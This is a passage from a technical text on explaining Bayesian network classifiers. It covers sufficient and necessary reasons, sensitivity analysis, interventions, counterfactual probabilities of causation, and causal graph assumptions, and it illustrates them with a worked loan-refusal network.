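A sufficient reason shows what was enough for the decision, but not how to change it. Necessary reasons do show this. Each is a statement that at least one of certain recorded facts holds, and making all of those facts false can change the decision.

Zhang and Darwiche illustrate both with a classifier that has three features, which we can call X, Y and Z. It puts a case in the positive class when

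(X or not Y) and (not X or not Y or Z)

This simplifies to "not Y, or both X and Z". In the example case, X is true, Y is false and Z is true. (The paper prints Z, which it calls F, as false, but its results only work if Z is true.) The positive classification has two sufficient reasons. One is that Y is false, and the other is that X and Z are both true. The necessary reasons are "X or not Y" and "not Y or Z". Making X false and Y true violates the first, and making Y true and Z false violates the second. Either pair of changes reverses the decision, but no single change does.

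The refusal table in the loan network contains probabilities, so it does not fix a decision for every file. Suppose the lender replaced the software with a rule that refuses any file whose probability in that table reaches some cut-off. The reasons for the decision on an applicant with both missed payments and high overdraft use would then depend on the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Sufficient reasons for the refusal | Smallest changes that would reverse it |
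|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Missed payments together with high overdraft use | Remove either |
| 0.50 | Missed payments | Remove the missed payments |
| 0.10 | Missed payments; high overdraft use | Remove both |

With a cut-off of 0.10, the lender could correctly say that the missed payments were enough for a refusal. If the applicant got them removed and applied again, the lender would refuse again because of the overdraft. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs the necessary reasons. A lender that gives only one sufficient reason may lead them to fix the wrong thing.

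When there are more than two possible decisions, the answer also depends on whether the person asks why the decision was made or why it was made instead of a particular alternative. Zhang and Darwiche describe a patient with high blood pressure, a positive scan and a normal heart rate, whom a classifier diagnoses with disease type 2. Changing the blood pressure to normal is enough to move the diagnosis away from type 2, but the new diagnosis is type 1. To reach type 0, at least two results must change, such as the blood pressure to normal and the scan to negative.

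Koopman and Renooij (2021) combine the two kinds of reason into "persuasive contrastive explanations". Each explanation gives a smallest set of recorded facts that is enough for the actual outcome, and a smallest set of changes that would produce the outcome the person expected. The patient might learn that high blood pressure and a positive scan were enough for type 2, and that normal blood pressure and a negative scan would have led to type 0. This seems better than either half alone because it explains both why the decision was made and what prevented a different one.

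All of these reasons require a compiled formula, and until recently compilation was often too slow. As Zhang and Darwiche's method works through the features, it checks whether the ones it has already fixed rule out a class. They do if a rival class is at least as probable for every state of the hidden variables that connect these features to the rest. No values of the remaining features can then make the ruled-out class more probable than its rival, so the method doesn't need to list those values.

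The new method finished 492 of 554 problems from five networks within a limit of four hours each, compared with 166 for the previous method. On one problem with 22 features, compilation took 30 seconds instead of nearly seven hours, and the resulting formula used 2,453 nodes to represent about 1.7 million different files. A harder problem from the same network took 32 minutes. Exact reasons are now practical for many classifiers of this size, but a lender that makes decisions with another kind of software could apply them only to a model of that software.

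### Reasons that hold for most files

A sufficient reason has to hold for every possible combination of the other features, so a single combination that almost never occurs can make an explanation longer. Probabilistic sufficient explanations relax this requirement. A set of facts qualifies if the decision would very probably be the same, given how likely the possible values of the other features are.

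Shih and colleagues discuss anchors, which are sets of recorded facts that make the same decision highly likely when the other facts are allowed to vary. They connect anchors to the same-decision probability, which is 1 for a sufficient reason but only has to be high for an anchor. In their admissions example, work experience is not a sufficient reason for admission, because an applicant with experience but poor grades might still be rejected. But their figures for the four features imply that the university admits about 81 percent of applicants with work experience, so work experience alone would be an anchor if the threshold were 80 percent.

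The explanation is shorter, but it no longer guarantees the decision. The stated reason would not be enough for nearly one in five applicants with work experience. That figure also depends on who applies. If the university began to attract experienced applicants with worse grades, the same fact could stop being an explanation even though the admission rule had not changed. An exact reason seems safer for a formal notice of refusal, and a probabilistic one is better suited to summarising how a classifier usually behaves.

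### How wrong the probabilities can be

So far the facts have varied while the network's probabilities have stayed fixed. Those probabilities are often guesses, especially for latent variables such as a disrupted income. Derks and de Waal describe sensitivity analysis as systematically changing a network's conditional probabilities to see how its output changes. Some changes barely affect the output, while others reverse a decision.

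For a single number, there is no need to try one value after another. Every joint state's probability is a product with one entry from each table. If we change one entry p, and the other entries in its row adjust in proportion, the probability of the evidence becomes a straight-line function of p. So does the probability of the evidence together with the hypothesis. A conditional probability is therefore one such function divided by another:

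P(h | e) = (a·p + b) / (c·p + d)

In the loan example, let p be the prior probability of a mix-up. Given a refusal, the probability of a mix-up is

0.5075p / (0.5075p + 0.15545(1 − p))

If the share of files that are mixed up, p, is 0.05, the probability that a refused file was mixed up is 0.147. This probability reaches the reviewer's threshold of 0.20 when p is about 0.071. So if eight files in a hundred were mixed up instead of five, the reviewer would be right to check after every refusal. Nobody records mix-ups, so the estimate of p could be wrong by that much, and the case for doing nothing is weaker than the gap between 0.147 and 0.20 suggests.

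A different conclusion may hold despite much larger errors in the network's probabilities. Given missed payments and high overdraft use, the probability of a disrupted income is 0.740. A disrupted income remains more likely than not unless its true prior probability, which is 0.10 in the network, is below 0.038.

Chan and Darwiche proved that if we change one yes-or-no probability in one row of a table from p to p′, the odds of any answer change by at most the same factor as the odds of p. The change multiplies the probability of each joint state by p′/p, by (1 − p′)/(1 − p) or by 1, depending on which entry of that row, if any, the state uses. The odds of an answer are one sum of these probabilities divided by another, so they can change by at most the ratio of the first two factors, which is the factor by which the odds of p change.

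Suppose the probability that missed payments appear when neither cause is present is 0.10 instead of 0.05. Its odds increase by a factor of 2.11, so the odds of a disrupted income given the file can change by at most a factor of 2.11. These odds fall from 2.85 to 1.81, a factor of 1.58, and the probability of a disrupted income falls from 0.740 to 0.644.

The limit also shows that precision matters more for probabilities near zero than for those near one half. Changing a probability from 0.500 to 0.509 can alter the odds of an answer by at most 4 percent, but the same increase from 0.001 to 0.010 can alter them tenfold. The probability of a rare fault may therefore be the most important number in the network for a diagnosis, though an expert asked to estimate it may think the difference between one in a thousand and one in a hundred is too small to worry about.

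### When the best explanation depends on one number

The most probable explanation needs a separate analysis because it can stay the same over a wide range of values for a table entry and then switch suddenly. Chan and Darwiche studied this case too. The joint states fall into three groups, depending on whether they use the altered entry, another entry from its row, or neither. Changing the entry multiplies every probability within a group by the same factor, so the group's most probable state stays the same. It is therefore enough to compare the most probable state from each group.

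When the only evidence is the refusal, the MPE depends on p, the prior probability of a disrupted income. The most probable state with a disrupted income has a joint probability with the refusal of 0.379p, and the most probable state without one has 0.0361(1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.087. The network sets p at 0.10, so the MPE includes a disrupted income, but if the true figure were 0.08, it would include neither cause.

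To find the MAP explanation over the two causes, we sum over the possible files before comparing. The joint probability of the refusal and a disrupted income alone is then 0.541p, and that of the refusal and neither cause is 0.104(1 − p), so the explanation changes from "neither cause" to a disrupted income alone only when p rises to 0.161. The two methods disagree whenever p is between 0.087 and 0.161. The network's value of 0.10 is much closer to the lower end, so an adviser who gave the MPE as the explanation would be relying on an estimate that would lead to a different MPE if it were slightly lower.

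Testing one number at a time can miss the effect of combined errors, just as testing one missing fact at a time can miss the effect of combinations. If the prior probability of a mix-up is 0.065 instead of 0.05, the probability of a mix-up after a refusal is 0.185. If instead only the rate of missed payments without either cause is wrong, and is 2 percent rather than 5 percent, the probability is 0.161. Both results are below the reviewer's threshold. With both errors present, however, the probability is 0.202, and the reviewer should check the file. None of these tests changes the arrows, so they cannot detect a mistake in the graph.

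### Asking what-if questions

Nicoletti and colleagues built this kind of test into BayesL, their language for questioning Bayesian networks. A user adds the change in square brackets after the query, and the program applies it to a temporary copy of the network. In a slightly simplified notation, the reviewer could ask

P(E = yes | R = yes) > 0.20 [E = yes ↦ 0.08]

If 8 percent of files were mixed up, the probability of a mix-up after a refusal would be 0.221, which is above 0.20.

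When a variable has more than two values, changing one probability requires changing the others too. BayesL keeps the others in proportion by multiplying each by (1 − q)/(1 − p), where p is the old value of the changed entry and q is the new one. In a network about students, an intelligent student on a difficult course gets a high, medium or low grade with probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Raising the first to 0.9 lowers the others to 0.06 and 0.04. Keeping the proportions fixed is convenient, but it is an assumption. If a course became easier in a way that only turned medium grades into high ones, the probability of a low grade would stay at 0.2 until no medium grades were left.

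A query can also combine several conditions, so an organisation could write down the properties its network should have and recheck them after every update. In a network for diagnosing printer faults, Nicoletti and colleagues asked about a network printer that produces no output. Even when they set the probability of a corrupt data file to 0.9, the probability of the application working correctly was at least 0.995, so that conclusion doesn't depend on a careful estimate of how often data files are corrupt.

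Tests of BayesL covered seven networks with between 5 and 1,041 variables. In the largest, a medical network called MUNIN, conditional queries took less than a second. A MAP query with two targets took 152 seconds, and a query for the most probable explanation (MPE) ran out of memory. Sampling answered the MPE query in 118 seconds, but with only a statistical guarantee. Repeating a conditional query with many different probability tables is therefore practical even in a large network, but repeating an MPE query may not be.

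Nicoletti and colleagues call these what-if scenarios counterfactual, which can mislead. Changing a probability table and repeating the query shows what the network would imply about applicants if its numbers were different, not what would have happened to this applicant if their income had not been disrupted.

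## From association to cause: interventions and counterfactuals

In the loan network, the probability of refusal is 0.372 for applicants with high overdraft use and 0.107 for those with low use. The difference of 0.265 is an association, and it overstates how much overdraft use itself affects the lender's system. People with high overdraft use are also more likely to have missed payments, because disrupted income causes both. Disrupted income is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together.

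### Setting a variable instead of observing it

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. If someone decided each applicant's overdraft use by tossing a coin, a disrupted income would no longer affect it, though it would still lead to missed payments. To calculate the result, we drop the table of the variable we set and keep all the others:

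P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(X = x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ), for every variable except X

This formula holds for joint states in which X has the value x, and all other states have probability zero. Nielsen and colleagues call it the truncated factorisation. It works only if the arrows stand for causes, a condition the next section examines.

For overdraft use, the formula gives

P(j, e, m, r | do(o)) = P(j) · P(e) · P(m | j, e) · P(r | m, o)

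Summing over j and e turns the first three factors into P(m), which leaves the adjustment formula:

P(r | do(o)) = Σₘ P(r | m, o) · P(m)

The ordinary conditional probability, P(r | o), is the same sum with P(m | o) in place of P(m). Missed payments appear on 22.9 percent of files with high overdraft use, 10.3 percent of files with low use and 13.5 percent of all files. When we observe overdraft use, we weight missed payments by the first figure if use is high and the second if it is low, but when we impose it, we use the third in both cases.

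| Probability of refusal | High overdraft | Low overdraft | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdraft use observed | 0.372 | 0.107 | 0.265 |
| Overdraft use imposed | 0.301 | 0.124 | 0.177 |

The association is therefore about one and a half times as large as the causal effect. That effect is an average over two groups of applicants. High overdraft use raises the probability of refusal by 0.35 for applicants with missed payments and by 0.15 for those without.

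The lender could calculate the effect from its own files, even though the confounder is latent. The confounding path runs from O back to J and then through M to R, and adjusting for M blocks it. More generally, a set of variables is suitable for adjustment if it blocks every path to the outcome that begins with an arrow into X, and contains nothing that X affects. Adjusting for the wrong variables can hide an effect completely. If we adjusted for missed payments and overdraft use, a disrupted income would appear to have no effect on refusals, because it affects the decision only through them.

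### A maze in which two clues always agree

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment at DeepMind in which observation alone gave the wrong idea of how a decision was made. The researchers placed trained software agents in a T-shaped maze with a floor of either grass or sand and a reward pill at the end of one arm. Agent A had trained only in mazes where the pill was on the left when the floor was sand and on the right when it was grass. Agent B had trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position.

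In the mazes that agent A knew, both agents nearly always found the pill, so an observer couldn't tell whether they were following the pill or the floor. The analysts' model had four variables: the pill's location, the floor, the arm the agent chose, and an unobserved confounder that made the pill and the floor vary together. For each run, the analysts picked one of the two familiar mazes at random, then decided at random whether to move the pill to the other arm. They estimated the probabilities from 1,000 complete runs.

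| Probability that the agent | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| goes left when the pill is seen on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| goes right when the pill is seen on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| goes left when the pill is placed on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| goes right when the pill is placed on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |

Agent A had learned to follow the floor. When the analysts set the floor instead of the pill, agent A chose the arm that went with it with a probability of 0.996 or 0.987, while agent B's choices were split almost evenly. (The paper's labels for grass and sand seem to be swapped in these last results, since they don't match its account of agent A's training.)

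The analysts used the adjustment formula, with the floor taking the place of missed payments in the loan example. But the formula requires data on what the agent does when the pill is on the left and the floor indicates the right, which never happens in the familiar mazes. More observation of those mazes could not have provided this data, so the analysts had to move the pill. A lender has the same problem if two facts always appear together in its files. The analysts also had only one other clue to suspect, and Déletang and colleagues point out that identifying a confounding factor can be much harder than discovering that one exists.

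### Explanation trees

The relevance measures in earlier sections use conditional probabilities, so they can select facts that had no effect on the outcome. The history of explanation trees illustrates what a causal measure adds. These trees were designed to show several competing explanations in one diagram. Each node is a variable, each branch is one of its values, and each path from the root to a leaf is an explanation.

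In Flores's 2005 version, the algorithm starts with the known facts and adds whichever variable gives the most information about the other candidates. It repeats this on every branch until the branch becomes too improbable or another variable would add too little information. The best explanation is the most probable path. Nielsen and colleagues object that the algorithm should choose variables by how much they contribute to the fact being explained, not by how much information they give about the other candidates. The algorithm also ignores the direction of the arrows, so it could explain rain by wet grass.

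Their causal explanation trees choose variables by causal information flow, a measure introduced by Ay and Polani. For the first variable in the tree, when the only known fact is the outcome e, it is

I(X → e) = Σₓ [P(x) · P(e | do(x)) / P(e)] · log [P(e | do(x)) / P*(e)]

where P*(e) is the average of P(e | do(x)) over the values of X, weighted by P(x). The logarithm compares the effect of imposing one value with the effect of imposing a value at random. A variable that has no influence on the outcome scores zero, however strongly the two are associated.

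The scores for the refusal, using natural logarithms, are 0.467 for missed payments, 0.197 for a disrupted income, 0.089 for high overdraft use and 0.066 for a mix-up. The tree therefore starts with missed payments. Once they are set, overdraft use has the highest score on both branches. Once both are set, neither latent cause has any further influence, so the tree ends. It contains exactly the two facts that the lender's system receives, whereas Most Relevant Explanation omitted one of them.

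With this method, known facts can also serve as explanations. If an analyst enters the whole file as evidence and asks about the refusal, missed payments score 0.94 and overdraft use 0.24, while the latent causes score zero. The method therefore explains the refusal rather than the contents of the file.

Nielsen and colleagues compared the methods on three small networks. In one, 70 percent of men recover from an illness without a drug and 60 percent with it, and the figures for women are 30 and 20 percent. Both the MPE and Flores's tree explained a recovery by the patient being a man who took the drug, although the drug makes recovery less likely. The causal tree gave a higher rank to men who had not taken it. In a medical network, the causal tree explained an abnormal X-ray by lung cancer or, if there was no lung cancer, by tuberculosis. For cases without lung cancer, Flores's tree used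 shortness of breath and bronchitis, which don't affect X-rays in that network.

These results favour the causal method but, like the earlier case studies, they depend on the reader's judgement. Another weakness is that the final ranking scores each path by how much imposing its values would raise the probability of the outcome, regardless of how likely those values are. A very rare cause that guarantees a refusal would therefore rank above a common one that usually leads to it.

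### Changing the file or changing the circumstances

"Set overdraft use to low" could mean that a clerk edits a field in the file or that the applicant pays off the debt. The loan network has one node for both, which is harmless because overdraft use affects nothing except the decision. But if overdraft fees also caused people to miss payments, paying off the debt would prevent some missed payments, while editing the field would not. The network would then need separate nodes for the real overdraft and the recorded one.

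Editing the file shows which recorded facts the software responded to. Deleting the missed payments from the file of an applicant who has both marks lowers the probability of refusal from 0.95 to 0.20. Changing the circumstances shows what in the person's life led to the refusal, or what they could do about it. Preventing a disrupted income would lower the probability of refusal from 0.57 to 0.13, although the file has no income field to edit.

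The same ambiguity underlies a dispute over using Shapley values, the averages over orders of entry, to divide a model's output among its inputs. To calculate them, we have to decide how to fill in the inputs we have not yet entered. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a person's true features from the values entered into the algorithm. Setting one entry does not change the others, so we should draw the others from their ordinary distribution, without conditioning on the entry we set. In their example, a model outputs its first input and ignores the second, but the two inputs are always identical. Conditioning gives the second input half the credit, while their method gives it none.

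*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) replies that the method of Janzing and colleagues ignores indirect causes. Its example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature. If an autumn day and a winter day are both 13 degrees, Janzing's method explains them in the same way, although 13 degrees is cold for autumn and warm for winter. When Heskes and colleagues intervene on a feature, they also let the features it affects in the real world change, so the season gets credit for its effect on temperature.

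We can compare the two methods on an applicant with a disrupted income and both marks on file, whose probability of refusal is 0.777 above the average.

| Share of the 0.777 given to | Changing entries only (Janzing and colleagues) | Changing circumstances (Heskes and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupted income | 0 | 0.218 |
| Missed payments | 0.582 | 0.424 |
| High overdraft use | 0.195 | 0.135 |

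Both columns are correct answers to different questions. The first seems right for a notice of refusal, because the software never received the applicant's income. The second would be more useful to a regulator who wants to know whether the system penalises people for losing their jobs.

### The worst case when people respond

People also change their circumstances, or their files, in response to a decision rule. Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska calculate how much damage such changes could do in *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (2021). They add the decision rule to a causal network as a new node, whose parents are the recorded features and whose probability table contains only zeros and ones. An analyst then chooses which variables people could alter and asks for the highest probability of some bad event under any such alteration, which may change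 a variable's probabilities or make it depend on different parents.

In the loan example, suppose the bad event is that the system accepts someone with a disrupted income, and that applicants can control their overdraft use. The probability of this event is 0.043, and it would rise to 0.062 if everyone with a disrupted income cleared their overdraft before applying. No change in overdraft use could raise it above 0.062, because low use improves an applicant's chance of acceptance whether or not they have missed payments.

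Larger networks have too many possible interventions to check. Finding the worst one is about as hard as finding a MAP explanation, so Wang and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds on the highest probability an intervention can produce. They compile the network and the rule into a single circuit of additions and multiplications. Replacing the additions for alterable variables with maximisations gives the upper bound in one pass. They find the lower bound by improving one row of a probability table at a time until no single change helps. On a car insurance network with about 10³⁶ possible interventions, the bounds on the highest probability of a missed high-cost claim were 0.327 and 0.343, and each took at most a few seconds to compute.

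In their main example, which uses the same network, an insurer predicts from a driver's age, driving history and model of car whether the driver's medical costs will exceed a threshold. The table gives upper limits for some of the changes customers could make.

| What customers can change | High cost, but predicted low | High cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Driving history | 7.2% | 7.2% |
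| Model of car | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| Cushioning inside the car | 6.1% | 12.9% |
| All three | 13.9% | 13.9% |

Customers who can hide their driving history can make the insurer miss every high-cost case, because the classifier always predicts low costs for someone with no history. Hiding it doesn't make accidents any more expensive. Cushioning is not an input to the classifier, so changing it can't fool the insurer, but worse cushioning leads to more injuries that the classifier fails to predict. The insurer would need to check records to deal with hidden histories, and collect another fact to deal with worse cushioning. An insurer that looked only at the rise in missed cases, to 7.2 percent with hidden histories and 6.1 percent with worse cushioning, could easily mistake the two for the same problem.

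### What would have happened in this case

An intervention describes what a change would do to applicants of a certain kind. A refused applicant may instead ask, "Would they have accepted me if my overdraft use had been low?" This is a counterfactual question, about what would have happened in this same case if something had been different. The refusal has already happened, and it may reveal something about the case that isn't in the file.

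The network's tables aren't enough to answer the question. Among applicants with missed payments on file, the system refuses 95 percent of those with high overdraft use and 60 percent of those with low use. We also need structural equations, which determine each variable's value from its parents and a background factor that the network leaves out. The equation for refusal is R = f(M, O, U), where U could be a random number or an unmodelled fact such as the size of the loan.

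Suppose U is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. At least two programs would fit the figures for applicants with missed payments.

| Overdraft use | One program refuses if | Another program refuses if |
|---|---|---|
| High | U is below 0.95 | U is above 0.05 |
| Low | U is below 0.60 | U is below 0.60 |

*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) sets out Pearl's three steps for answering a counterfactual. We update the background factor using what happened, change the variable in question, and work out the new result. If the lender uses the program on the left, the refusal shows that U was below 0.95. Low overdraft use would have led to acceptance if U was at least 0.60, and given the refusal, the probability of that is 0.35 / 0.95, or 0.368. If the lender uses the program on the right, the refusal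 shows that U was above 0.05, and the probability that low overdraft use would have led to acceptance is 0.40 / 0.95, or 0.421.

No collection of past decisions can tell these programs apart, because each application gets a decision with only one level of overdraft use. A randomised experiment couldn't do it either. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a given cause, when both did occur. They prove that, without confounding, it lies between

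[P(r | high) − P(r | low)] / P(r | high) and min[P(r | high), P(not r | low)] / P(r | high)

with zero as the lower limit if the first expression is negative. For applicants with missed payments, these limits are 0.368 and 0.421, and no method could narrow them without a further assumption. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends such limits to outcomes with several ordered levels, so they could also apply to a lender that offers different interest rates.

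The range is still narrow enough to show that low overdraft use would probably not have prevented this applicant's refusal, whichever program the lender uses. The corresponding range for missed payments is 0.789 to 0.842, so the applicant would probably have been accepted without them. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held someone responsible for a harm if exposure more than doubled its probability. Without confounding, an increase that large guarantees a probability of necessity above one half. Missed payments multiply this applicant's probability of refusal by 4.75, but high overdraft use multiplies it by only 1.58.

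We can get a single number by assuming monotonicity, meaning that high overdraft use never turns a refusal into an acceptance. This rules out the program on the right and gives 0.368. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, question the idea that a hidden factor always fixes the result. If the decision is truly random once the file is known, the refusal gives no information about what the system would have done with a different file, so the probability of acceptance with low overdraft use is 0.40. This holds only if the network leaves out no other cause of the decision. If there are hidden factors, the answer is again a range. Under a weaker form of monotonicity, in which high overdraft use never lowers the probability of refusal whatever the hidden factors are, that range is 0.368 to 0.417.

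A lender can often do better than any of these estimates by running its software again. Déletang and colleagues could rewind their simulator, change one thing and continue with the same random numbers. Similarly, a lender that keeps the complete input and any random numbers the software used can change the overdraft field and see whether the decision changes. This shows what the software would have decided if that field had been different, but not what would have happened if the applicant had lived differently. Answering that second question would also require equations for how the rest of the file came about.

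### Scores for contrastive counterfactuals

Galhotra and colleagues used these probabilities to build LEWIS, an explanation system that generates sentences about how likely a decision would have been to change if an attribute had had a different value. For a positive decision, LEWIS reports a necessity score, the probability that a worse value would have reversed the decision. For a negative decision, it reports a sufficiency score, the probability that a better value would have reversed it. In their example, which uses German credit data, an applicant called Irrfan, whose loan was approved, would have had a 53 percent probability of refusal with a worse credit history. Another applicant, Maeve, was refused but would have had a 28 percent probability of approval if her loan had been for furniture.

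The sufficiency score of low overdraft use for a refused applicant is the same quantity as Tian and Pearl's necessity of high overdraft use for the refusal. Only the choice of which decision to call positive has changed. LEWIS doesn't need the structural equations, but it does need a causal graph. It calculates limits from past data or, if the decision rule is monotone, an exact score. For an attribute x′ that we replace with a better value x, with other recorded facts k, the score is

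[Σ_c P(accept | c, x, k) · P(c | x′, k) − P(accept | x′, k)] / P(refuse | x′, k)

where c stands for the variables needed for adjustment. The sum weights them by how common they are among people with the original value, since these are the people the question is about.

Under monotonicity, low overdraft use has an average score of 0.527 among refused applicants with high use. The score is 0.368 for those who also have missed payments and 0.75 for those who don't. Giving the average to an applicant with missed payments would overstate how much their overdraft use mattered.

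LEWIS also recommends changes, searching for the set that takes the least effort among those whose sufficiency score reaches a chosen level. For the applicant with both marks, removing the missed payments has a score of 0.789, and removing both marks has a score of 0.947. If the required level is 0.75, removing the missed payments is enough, but at 0.90 the applicant has to change both. The user chooses this level and specifies how much effort each change takes, so the recommendation depends on those choices as well as the data.

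Because it uses a causal graph, LEWIS can score attributes that the algorithm never receives. Galhotra and colleagues give the example of an online shop that set prices by customers' distance from competitors' stores. The shop didn't use income, but people with lower incomes tended to live farther away and so paid more. A method that examined only the algorithm's inputs would have missed the link between income and price.

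### When either cause would have been enough

Counterfactual scores can fail when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. Under the previous section's rule with a cut-off of 0.10, removing only one of an applicant's two marks would not reverse the refusal, so each mark has a probability of necessity of zero. It would be wrong to conclude from this that neither mark caused the refusal.

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, deal with this using the example of two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest. If one match is enough to burn it down, the forest would still have burned if only one of them had dropped a match. They therefore allow us to change other variables, with some restrictions, before testing whether something is a cause. If we suppose that the second arsonist dropped no match, the forest burns only if the first one did, so the first match counts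 as a cause. By the same reasoning, each mark on the file was a cause of the refusal.

An explanation, in their account, depends on what the person asking already knows. It has to meet four conditions:

- The outcome occurs in every situation the person considers possible.
- Wherever the explanation is true in those situations, it is a sufficient cause of the outcome.
- No part of the explanation would do the same job alone.
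- The person considers the explanation possible but doesn't already know it to be true.

Suppose an applicant knows the rule but has seen only the refusal. With a cut-off of 0.10, "missed payments" and "high overdraft use" are both explanations. With a cut-off of 0.90, a refusal is possible only if the file has both marks, so the applicant can infer them and nothing is left to explain. Most applicants don't know the rule, and the full definition allows an explanation to include part of the causal model. Someone asking why Mr Johansson has lung cancer may need to hear that he worked with asbestos or that asbestos causes lung cancer, depending on which of these they don't already know.

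Halpern and Pearl's fourth condition conflicts with the view of Nielsen and colleagues, who accept rain as the explanation of wet grass even when the rain is already known. The condition suits a conversation, where repeating what someone knows is unhelpful, but not a notice of refusal under the US credit rules, because a lender has to give its actual reasons even if the applicant could have guessed them.

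Few explanations guarantee the outcome in every possible situation, so Halpern and Pearl also define partial explanations. If Victoria has a tan, "she went to the Canary Islands" explains it only if the weather was sunny. If the probability of sun was 0.9, given her trip and her tan, the explanation has a "goodness" of 0.9. Goodness is separate from the probability that she went there at all, and raising one can lower the other. For example, adding "and it was sunny" makes the explanation complete but less probable.

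Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) extends their definition to questions that compare two outcomes. Some compare a decision with an alternative that didn't happen, as already discussed. Others compare two real decisions, such as "Why did the system refuse me but accept my neighbour?" The answer must then be a difference between the two cases that mattered to the outcome. If both applicants have missed payments but only the refused one has high overdraft use, the overdraft may be the answer. But the loan network gives a refusal probability of 0.60 even with missed payments and low overdraft use. Two neighbours with identical files could therefore receive different decisions, and nothing in either file would explain why.

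## What the causal graph assumes, and what follows when it is wrong

Imposing high overdraft use on every applicant would give a refusal probability of 0.301, but only if the arrows in the loan network are right. Conditional and MAP queries require only a correct joint distribution, whether or not the arrows represent causes. For their causal explanation trees, Nielsen and colleagues assume that every link has a direction and represents direct causation, that the distribution is "faithful" to the graph, and that no variables share a hidden common cause. They add that graphs learned from data often leave some links without a direction, which an expert may then have to supply.

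### Four assumptions

The causal Markov condition says that each variable, once we know its direct causes, is independent of everything except its own effects. Every query relies on part of this condition, because the network's probability tables multiply to the correct joint distribution only if the independences in the graph hold. Predicting the effects of interventions also requires each variable's parents to be its direct causes. Suppose some applicants never open their post, so they miss payments and run up overdrafts even when their incomes are steady. Missed payments and overdrafts would then be related even among people with the same income. The loan network treats them as independent once income is known, so even its answers to conditional queries would be wrong.

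The obvious repair is to add the unopened post to the graph, because the Markov condition is plausible only for a set of variables that includes their common causes. This requirement is called causal sufficiency. *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) defines a set as causally sufficient if it contains every variable that directly causes at least two of its members. Conditional queries about recorded facts don't require causal sufficiency. Calculating the effect of an intervention from recorded facts requires either causal sufficiency or a suitable set of variables to adjust for, and many algorithms that learn graphs from data assume causal sufficiency. The lender's files are not causally sufficient because they leave out disrupted income. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) considers such failures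 inevitable in practice.

Faithfulness is the converse of the Markov condition. It requires every independence in the distribution to follow from the graph. Calculating conditional probabilities and interventions from a correct graph doesn't require faithfulness, but learning the graph with an algorithm does, because the algorithm treats independence as proof that two variables have no arrow between them. Suppose the lender introduces a hardship scheme that makes it more lenient towards people with disrupted incomes, and this exactly offsets the effect of their missed payments and overdrafts. Disrupted income then has two opposing effects on refusal but no correlation with it, so the algorithm leaves out the direct arrow from disrupted income to refusal that represents the scheme. A causal explanation tree would also go wrong, because the information flow from disrupted income to refusal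 would be zero.

Faithfulness can fail in ways other than exact cancellation. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) studies "exclusive or" relations. If a fraud check flags every form on which two yes-or-no answers differ, and each answer is independently "yes" half the time, neither answer alone correlates with the flag. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) describes a large class of systems whose zero correlations persist despite small changes in their parameters and any amount of further data. A good thermostat, for example, matches the heating to the weather so well that the room temperature hardly varies, and therefore hardly correlates with the heating that controls it.

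*Causal Razors* (2023) distinguishes between adopting such conditions as rules for rejecting candidate graphs and believing that the true causal graph satisfies them. An algorithm can produce a graph using only the rules, but an applicant who acts on a causal explanation is relying on the true graph to satisfy the conditions.

The fourth assumption is that the graph has no loops (acyclicity), and every query relies on it. *Let's DAG in*, a guide for behavioural ecologists, points out that a researcher therefore has to decide which of two variables is the cause in the situation under study. This is hard when each affects the other, as when a refused loan applicant relies on an overdraft, which makes the next loan harder to get.

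### Two graphs with the same probabilities

Even if all four assumptions hold, data may not determine the direction of every arrow, because different graphs can imply the same independences. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders with unlinked parents. The loan network has two such colliders, missed payments and the refusal, which settle the direction of four arrows. The remaining arrow, between disrupted income and overdraft use, can point either way.

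To reverse it, we give high overdraft use a prior probability of 0.25 and make disrupted income depend on it, with a probability of 0.28 if use is high and 0.04 if it is low. The joint probabilities don't change. For example, the probability of disrupted income and high overdraft use was 0.10 × 0.70 and is now 0.25 × 0.28, both of which equal 0.07. But the causal claim is now that heavy borrowing disrupts people's incomes, perhaps because the strain leads them to lose their jobs.

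| Query | Income affects overdraft use | Overdraft use affects income |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of disrupted income, given both marks on file | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| MAP explanation of a refusal | Neither cause | Neither cause |
| Refusal, high overdraft use observed | 0.372 | 0.372 |
| Refusal, high overdraft use imposed | 0.301 | 0.372 |
| Refusal, low overdraft use imposed | 0.124 | 0.107 |
| Refusal, disrupted income imposed | 0.57 | 0.45 |

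In the reversed graph, overdraft use has no causes, so imposing it has the same result as observing it. This illustrates Renooij's warning against reading causes into arrows. Collecting more files would not help, because *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching* (2023) notes that independence tests can identify only the equivalence class, even when causal sufficiency and faithfulness hold.

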